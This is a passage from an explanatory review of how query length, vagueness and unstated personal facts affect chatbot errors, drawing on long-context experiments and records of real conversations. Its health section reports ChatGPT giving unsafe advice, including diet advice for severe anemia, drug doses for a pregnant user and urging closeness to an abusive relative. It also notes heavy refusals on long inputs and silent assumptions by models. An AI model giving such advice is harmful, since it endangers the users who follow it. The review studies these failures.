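Here, longer open questions are associated with more errors, but length makes no difference when the query includes a passage. Long queries still look safer overall because queries with a passage lead to fewer errors, and three-quarters of long queries include one, compared with a quarter of short ones. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

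The odds ratio of 0.81 comes from the regression without scenario terms, so it does not correct for this mix. It is good evidence that supplying a source text helps, but not that typing a longer question does.

### Why longer open questions had more errors

Watson and colleagues sorted the queries in each scenario by length, divided them into equal groups and plotted the share of Risky queries in each group. The share rises with length for open questions, stays low and nearly flat for questions with a passage, and lies in between for multiple-choice questions.

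The rise could come from the mix of datasets. HotpotQA supplies about 72,000 of the 202,248 open questions, and Watson and colleagues name it as one of the riskiest sources. Its questions tend to be long because they require facts from more than one article and have to mention enough to link them. Errors may therefore be more common on long questions because more of those questions come from HotpotQA. The SQuADv2 questions without their passages are also risky but often short, which would flatten the curve. Separate curves for each dataset would help settle this, but the researchers did not publish them.

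Another possible reason is that longer questions ask for more information. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares models' answers to the same factual questions asked separately and combined in one longer query. Almost all the models were more accurate on the separate questions. In the combined queries, accuracy fell steadily from the first requested fact to the fifth.

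The number of items in a prompt seems to matter more than the number of words. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports that models performed worse as they had to process more items in one prompt, but that padding each item with irrelevant text barely changed their performance.

A small test of ordinary short inputs found no effect of length. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) reports average quality scores for answers to 403 inputs of 3 to 47 tokens, split into four groups by length. From the shortest group to the longest, the averages were 4.58, 4.52, 4.69 and 4.64. These scores measure overall quality, so a fluent but false answer might still score well.

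### Why vagueness might matter more in short queries

The associations between the survey's properties and risk also varied with query length. Watson and colleagues divided the queries into 30 equal groups by length and compared those with and without each property. The gap in risk for lack of specificity and for excessive details was largest among the shortest queries. Answerable queries and queries with a clear intention had lower risk at every length. The researchers conclude that adding a time, place or name is especially important in short, open questions.

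A plausible explanation is that a short query provides no context to clarify its meaning. For example, a user who asks "When was the bridge opened?" hasn't named the bridge, but if they add that they are walking from Durham Cathedral to the railway station, the model can use the route to narrow down which bridge they mean.

However, the gap could narrow with length even if vagueness had the same odds ratio at every length. If the comparison combines the scenarios, most of the longest queries have a passage and already have a low risk. When the risk is low, the same odds ratio produces a smaller percentage-point gap.

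This can't explain why the gap would narrow among open questions alone. The survey's odds ratio of 2.38 for lack of specificity would raise a risk of 30% to about 50%, and a risk of 50% to about 70%, so the gap would be about 20 points in both cases. Watson and colleagues describe the largest gaps as occurring in "shorter, open-ended prompts", which suggests that the narrowing is real. But many short, vague open questions are SQuADv2 questions without their passages, which could widen the gap among short queries.

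Adding text to a prompt helps only if it addresses what is missing, so a long prompt can be as vague as a short one about the point that matters. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, every prompt stated ten requirements, but models were still more likely to miss requirements that the prompt left out.

Excessive details need a different explanation, because an aside makes a query longer. One possible explanation is that, among queries of equal length, those with an aside have fewer words left to identify the subject. A 15-word question with a seven-word aside has only eight. There is also less evidence for excessive details, because the 7,141 queries that contain them average only 238 per length group, compared with about 2,200 for lack of specificity. The shortest groups probably contain far fewer than 238.

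Some experimental evidence suggests that a short irrelevant aside can cause most of the harm that a longer one does. When Kukreja and colleagues put irrelevant text of 1 to 300 tokens before a question, the loss of support for the right answer leveled off at about 50 tokens. The loss was about as large when the text came after the question or in the middle of it. It may level off at a different length in a chatbot.

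### Experiments with thousands of tokens

A typical open question in the survey has perhaps 10 to 40 tokens, but much of the research on input length, including the experiments below, uses inputs of thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens. An input of 30,000 tokens is about 22,000 words. A trend in one of these ranges is poor evidence about the other.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the beginning of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. They report that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew longer, and not mainly because models failed to find the facts. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word from 30,000-token inputs, but its accuracy in answering them still dropped by 24.2%.

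Performance also fell when the filler was only spaces. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, the losses for two small open models ranged from 7% to 48%, depending on the task. Larger commercial models were usually steadier. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school math, 1 on the exam questions and none on adding up three numbers, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the math. A Claude model reportedly lost 68 points on the exam questions, but its published results for two other tasks are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error in its figures.

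The researchers then hid the filler from the two open models, leaving only the facts and the question visible. The question stayed in its original position, up to 30,000 tokens after the facts. Llama's score on a coding test still fell by 50 points, compared with 19.4 when the filler was visible spaces. Du and colleagues conclude that length harms performance even without any distraction.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because hiding the filler creates an input unlike anything in training. In a retrieval test in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible cost nothing. Long runs of spaces can be unusually harmful too. The same paper gives exam scores for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with different kinds of filler in inputs of 4,096 tokens:

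| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

The spaces had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. The exam test with visible text stops at about 4,000 tokens, so it doesn't rule out that length worsens answers at 30,000.

### When length costs little and when it costs a lot

A model's attention to the right passage depends on both the amount of other text and how strongly that text competes. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, explain this with the standard formula for attention. Each document gets a relevance score *s*, and its share of the model's attention is *e*ˢ divided by the sum of *e*ˢ over all the documents. In their illustration, the right document scores 9, a misleading one 8 and a neutral one 1. Applying the formula to different mixtures gives these shares:

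| Other documents in the input | Share of attention on the right document |
|---|---|
| 100 neutral | 97% |
| 1,000 neutral | 75% |
| 90 neutral, 10 misleading | 21% |
| 100 misleading | 3% |

Using ten times as much neutral text lowers the share by 22 points, while replacing ten neutral documents with misleading ones lowers it by 76. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because real models have many attention heads with different scores. In tests with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of misleading documents caused a disproportionate amount of the damage.

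When Gao and colleagues filtered out misleading documents, most of the improvement came from shortening the input. Removing the misleading content itself helped substantially only when almost no misleading documents were left.

Du and colleagues shortened the input by having the model copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only those facts and the question. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised a small Mistral model's score on school math from 35.5% to 66.7%. A user can do the same by copying the relevant paragraphs of a long document into a new conversation.

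### Invented answers about long documents

The experiments above mostly measure wrong answers to questions that the input can answer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) also asked about people, things and details that did not appear in the supplied documents, so any specific answer was made up. Roig tested 35 open models, all with 32,000 tokens of documents and some also with up to 200,000. The table shows the lowest rate of made-up answers for each of six models across the settings tested.

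| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |

Roig reports that the lowest rate of invented answers was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens and that every model exceeded 10% at 200,000. These figures are for different models, because GLM 4.5, the best at 32,000 tokens, was not among the 11 models tested at 200,000. Qwen3 Next, the best at 200,000 tokens, started at 7% and rose by only about 3 points. GLM 4.6 started at the same rate but invented answers to more than two-thirds of these questions at 200,000.

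A July 2026 test of five mostly newer models had a very different result. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a fictional encyclopedia with 8,780 entries. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models recalled 98% to 100% of the requested facts from inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. They invented nothing in 5,760 answers to questions about facts absent from the text, with some inputs as long as 512,000 tokens.

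Some of that perfect record may come from models refusing to answer, which counted as correct when the fact was missing. On a separate set of questions that stated something false about an entry, Claude Haiku refused 0% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 79% at 512,000. But most of the models rarely refused on short inputs and still invented nothing there, so reflexive refusal can't fully explain the record.

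The two sets of questions also differed. Some of Roig's questions were about a detail that was missing from one document but could appear in others, so the model could answer with a plausible value from the wrong document. Every entry in Eliav's encyclopedia had a unique name, which probably made it easier to check what the entry said. Neither study tested neutral filler, so longer inputs also contained more entries or documents that could be confused with the right one.

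Differences between models can outweigh very large differences in length. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in text from Balzac's novels and asked four models to find them. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99% of them in inputs of a million tokens, while Claude Haiku 4.5 found 68% at 175,000. Telling GPT-5-mini not to make anything up reduced its inventions, but at its maximum input length of 272,000 tokens, the instruction also lowered the share of facts it found from 89% to 72%.

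The effect of length also depends on the task. In Roig's tests, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on questions about a single document fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 82% at 200,000. On questions that required combining several documents, it fell from 93% to 61%. A model can therefore recall single facts well and still answer poorly when a question needs many of them.

### How long real queries are

People's queries are usually far shorter than any of these inputs. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, sampled 1,000 queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia. The median length was 5.5 words and the mean was 7. Many Danish compounds are single words, which lowers the count a little. A typical query was "Menneskets anatomi" ("human anatomy").

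Short queries can still be specific enough for a search to find sources. A search without a language model's help found sources for 72.2% of the real queries, often because the user had simply named a topic. Queries written by language models averaged 10 to 20 words, yet in tests over 90% of them appeared to need a language model to expand or rewrite them first. Results from wordy test queries may therefore mislead researchers about what real users need.

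People write somewhat more to chatbots than to a search box. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, reports a median of 13 tokens per user message, or about ten words, which stayed roughly the same as conversations went on. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a median of 19 words for users' text in customer-service records and 111 words for text written by language models playing customers.

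For messages like these, the survey's results on short, open questions are much more relevant than experiments with 30,000 tokens of filler. But the input usually also includes the earlier conversation, and the model's own replies soon make up most of that. The typical reply in *ThoughtTrace* was about 560 tokens long, so after ten exchanges the input would be nearly 6,000 tokens, even if the user had typed only about 100 words. The long-input experiments start to matter for an ordinary user when a pasted report or contract adds tens of thousands more.

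## Records of real conversations and unsafe advice

In many of these short messages, people ask for advice about their own lives, and there is often no reference answer to check the reply against. Researchers have instead rated how dangerous the advice would be to follow, most extensively for health.

### Health conversations that users donated

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories. A program on each person's device removed names and email addresses before the donation. The 202,590 conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026, and 15,555 of them were about health.

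Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored ChatGPT's replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The scores were based on how likely the advice was to cause harm, how serious the harm would be and whether the reply included adequate warnings. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and the researchers called it high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

The median score was 6 in every country, so most conversations scored well. But 21% to 26% were high-risk, depending on the country, and more than half of users in each country had at least one high-risk conversation.

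That doesn't mean one answer in five was unsafe, because a long conversation has more chances to include a bad reply. If each reply independently had a 3% chance of a low score, about 22% of eight-reply conversations would be high-risk (1 − 0.97⁸).

The rate depended strongly on the type of question. The table shows the range across the four countries.

| Type of question | High-risk conversations |
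|---|---|
| Managing a condition, medication or care | 40–48% |
| Symptoms, health concerns and test results | 33–40% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 23–34% |
| General health information | 8–12% |

The riskiest types are those where a good answer depends most on facts about the person. This would fit with missing facts causing many of the unsafe answers, but these types could also be riskier because mistakes about symptoms and drugs are more dangerous in general.

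One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each. In 50, ChatGPT either failed to refer the user to a professional or gave advice beyond its competence. In 36, its guidance was wrong, misinterpreted or directly harmful. For example, it advised diet and exercise for a user with severe anemia who needed urgent care, and gave a pregnant user specific drug doses without telling her to consult anyone. Many of these answers were unsafe because of what they left out. These findings support the judge's ratings, but the researcher's reading was not an independent clinical review.

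### Newer versions of ChatGPT

The high-risk rate rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 were in between and had nearly identical rates. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 everywhere, but the GPT-5.2 figures come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country. The small model GPT-5-mini had rates of 30% to 41%, compared with 19% to 24% for GPT-5.

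Differences in question type or country don't explain the rise. The rate also rose among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, from 19.0% with GPT-5 to 27.8% with GPT-5.1. But these people may have asked harder questions later.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less and keep people talking for longer. Each conversation is scored by its worst reply, so longer conversations could raise the rate even if individual replies were as safe as before. Comparing single replies would help separate these explanations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude only that risk did not fall as ChatGPT was upgraded.

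### The same answer for a particular person

For the first scores, the researchers gave the judge only the reply and the few exchanges before it. They then had another model use each user's earlier conversations to compile a health profile, including chronic conditions, lifestyle and mental state. Gemini scored the same replies again with the profile. They could do this for 5,657 conversations from 427 users.

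Rescoring the conversations with the profile of the person asking raised the high-risk share from 29.3% to 44.9% overall, and by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. About one in four conversations that had looked low-risk were rated high-risk after rescoring. Only 6% to 10% of the conversations that had looked high-risk lost that rating. These users' conversations were riskier than average even before the rescoring, so the rates don't apply to all health conversations.

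The share of fitness advice rated high-risk rose the most, from 28–38% to 55–68%. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises for muscle toning. The judge scored this 6 at first, then 1 when it was given the information that the user had had surgery on the small intestine and risked a severe hernia. In another case, ChatGPT encouraged a user to become closer to a relative. The score fell from 7 to 1 because the user's profile recorded that this relative had abused the user in childhood.

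Part of the increase may come from the scoring instructions. The second version allowed the judge to subtract a point for a highly vulnerable user, which is enough to turn a 4 into a high-risk 3. That deduction can't explain the whole increase, because 12% to 15% of conversations lost at least three points. The separate ratings for likelihood of harm, severity and warnings also got worse, although their scales had not changed. But reading a list of someone's health problems may lead the judge to rate any advice as riskier. Scoring some replies with a different user's profile would show the size of this effect.

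### When the prompt includes the missing facts

Rescoring an answer shows that it is unsuitable for a particular person, but not that it is unsuitable because the person left something out. ChatGPT might have recommended the same exercises if the user had mentioned the surgery. Finding out requires a paired-prompt experiment.

Kempermann and colleagues ran one in the second part of their study. In the first part, they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money, such as how to choose between paying off debt and investing. Professionals in the two fields wrote fictional profiles of people who might ask them. OpenAI's o3 scored each answer twice, once without a profile and once with one, on the seven-point scale that the ChatGPT study later adopted. The drop from 5 to 3 mentioned earlier was for highly vulnerable people, who had several problems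 at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. For people with low vulnerability, the answers still scored 5 to 6 with the profile.

The researchers then added one, three or five facts from the profile to the prompt, such as the person's income, debts and savings, and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable people, the score given with the full profile rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score given without the profile.

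So disclosure helped somewhat. The remaining gap is weaker evidence that disclosure isn't enough, because this judge could also subtract a point for high vulnerability, and the gap was about one point. The study also had no expert ratings to check the judge against.

To choose which facts to add, they asked professionals to rank 14 factors by importance for safe advice, and asked 100 regular chatbot users per theme which factors they would be most likely to mention. The two rankings shared an average of 4.5 of their top five factors for health and 3.75 for finance, so it is not surprising that they led to similar scores. So people seem to recognize what matters when they see a list, although they may not think of it when writing a real prompt.

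Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, tested how models that accept images respond when they lack relevant facts about the user. They paired photos and questions with fictional user profiles in 5,181 scenarios. In their example, food that looks like a reasonable choice is dangerous for a user with a nut allergy. When not given the profile, eight models answered directly in 86% to 99% of cases instead of asking for more information, and none averaged more than 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any subject area.

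All eight models scored substantially higher when they received the profile. Some of that improvement was automatic, because the scoring rewarded tailored advice, which a model can't give without knowing anything about the user. The scenarios were also designed so that the hidden fact mattered. Even so, the models wrote different answers when they had the profile, an effect that rescoring old answers can't measure.

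### A clear question can still lack a crucial fact

"Which exercises will tone my muscles?" is underspecified in the same way as the earlier question about fasting if the user has had intestinal surgery. Someone checking it for a missing time, place or name would probably find nothing wrong, because the question is clear and has one obvious reading.

The survey by Watson and colleagues was not designed to find cases where a missing personal fact makes advice unsafe, so its estimates are little help in judging how often this happens. The experiments on unstated requirements are a closer match because they left out conditions that a good answer had to meet.

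Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that in most of the high-risk cases they examined, the user had already given ChatGPT the missing fact, either in the same conversation or in an earlier one. If it was in the same conversation, the model failed to use information it had, and a more complete prompt might not have helped. The model could use a fact from an earlier conversation only if a memory feature carried it over.

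Following the advice to start a new conversation for each subject removes distracting material, but it may also remove the only mention of an allergy or an operation. Users who want health advice should mention any relevant condition or medication again, even if they have told the same chatbot before.

### A trial with members of the public

People may not know which symptoms matter, or may mention them only when asked. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read a description of a medical problem as though it were their own, then decided what kind of care they needed and named the conditions they thought were relevant. The descriptions included lifestyle details and medical history that weren't needed, so participants had to choose what to pass on.

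The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.9% on average |
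| Model at any point in a conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer after using a model | below 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used a model. All groups were about equally good at choosing the right level of care. People with a model chose correctly in less than 44.2% of cases, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

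Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

Incomplete messages can explain only part of the poor results. The models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. Missing symptoms could account for much of that drop. The larger drop, from 69% to below 35%, was between the models mentioning a relevant condition and participants naming one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants had trouble picking the right ones.

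Similar messages could also lead to very different advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in nearly the same way. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

The trial randomized the source of help, not the completeness of the messages, so it doesn't measure how much harm the omissions caused. The participants also weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking about symptoms.

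When the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, which was far more often than real people did. Many experiments on incomplete requests also use a model to play the user. If those simulated users pass on information as well as the simulated patients did, the experiments may underestimate how much goes wrong with real users.

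### False answers in everyday conversations

Other records include false answers outside medicine. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) selected 400 conversations, each with two questions and two replies, from a public collection of one million. Human annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 exchanges. The rate was 60% for both math and number problems and questions about dates and calendars, and 42% for questions about AI models.

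The definition is broad enough that a third of the cases (85 of 251) were replies that conflicted with the request, such as a description of amphetamine when the user had asked how to make it. In 157 of the 800 exchanges (about 20%), the reply contradicted known facts. All the conversations date from April to August 2023, so current models would probably do much better, particularly in math.

In *WallM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) describe a general-purpose chatbot they ran on WhatsApp using GPT and Claude models. Its first 96 users came from Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States. In a sample of about 360 queries, about 9% of the answers were unacceptable because they were inaccurate or presented outdated information too vaguely for the user to notice it was outdated. Many of these answers concerned current news, product details or local matters.

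Users left nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable answers unchallenged, even when the researchers counted rephrasing the question as a challenge. The numbers are small, since 9% of 360 is only about 32 answers. The 9% and 31% figures aren't comparable because the two studies used different models, questions and definitions.

In a much larger study, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure, including answers that were true but missed the user's goal. Here too, users usually did not complain, giving no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures.

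Many of those users had no chance to object, because 63% of all the conversations contained only one message from the user. Even in longer conversations, users did not complain about 50% of the failures, so complaints are a poor measure of how often a chatbot is wrong.

Potts and Sudhof also sent 2,000 of the real prompts to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original replies failed 41.7% of the time, and the newer models' replies failed less than 10% of the time. The improvement was smaller for behavior related to underspecification. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of replies that went ahead without clarifying the request fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, and the share that made a silent assumption fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. Some of those assumptions may have been reasonable, since the newer models' failure rate of less than 10% also includes every other kind of mistake.

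### Why these records reveal little about wording

These studies, including *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, sort conversations by topic, by what the user wanted or by how the answer failed.

 

That 2026 study sorted 14,727 real prompts into nine topic areas. None of these studies compares error rates for queries with and without a property such as negation or a false presupposition.

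Eltigani and colleagues came closest, because they also recorded the form of their users' queries. About 22% needed additional context, 11% were lists of keywords and 9% contained spelling errors. In 36% of the queries that needed context, or about 8% of all queries, nothing relevant appeared earlier in the conversation, so the chatbot could only guess or ask for the missing information.

The researchers did not report whether queries that needed context got worse answers, and their sample is too small to tell. If the error rate were the same for all queries, only about seven of the 32 unacceptable answers would be to the 80 or so queries that needed context, and a few more or fewer could easily be due to chance.

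*RealSWE* (2026) classified 718 requests that software developers sent to coding agents, according to the information they contained and their formality, sentence type, certainty and perspective. Most were casual, confident commands that didn't use the first person. The researchers used these results to rewrite test prompts in a more realistic style.

The researchers first had to remove many prompts that the logs recorded as user messages but the developers hadn't written. One group of 523 prompts consisted mostly of plans generated by Claude Code. Skipping this step could lead researchers to mistake a model's writing habits for those of its users.

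Real conversations also provide a possible counterexample to the advice to be specific. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares conversations by simulated users with 2,124 collected conversations in which people planned trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill. People wrote much shorter messages than the simulated users, averaging 37 tokens compared with 178, but asked slightly more specific questions. Their conversations also contained more reported hallucinations, which the researchers attribute to requests for details such as weather forecasts and web links.

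The comparison is weak, because the people flagged hallucinations in their own conversations, while outside annotators checked the simulated ones. The two sets of conversations also used different mixes of models. But the explanation is plausible, because a request can be specific and still require information the model doesn't have, such as next Tuesday's weather in a named town when the model has no live forecast.
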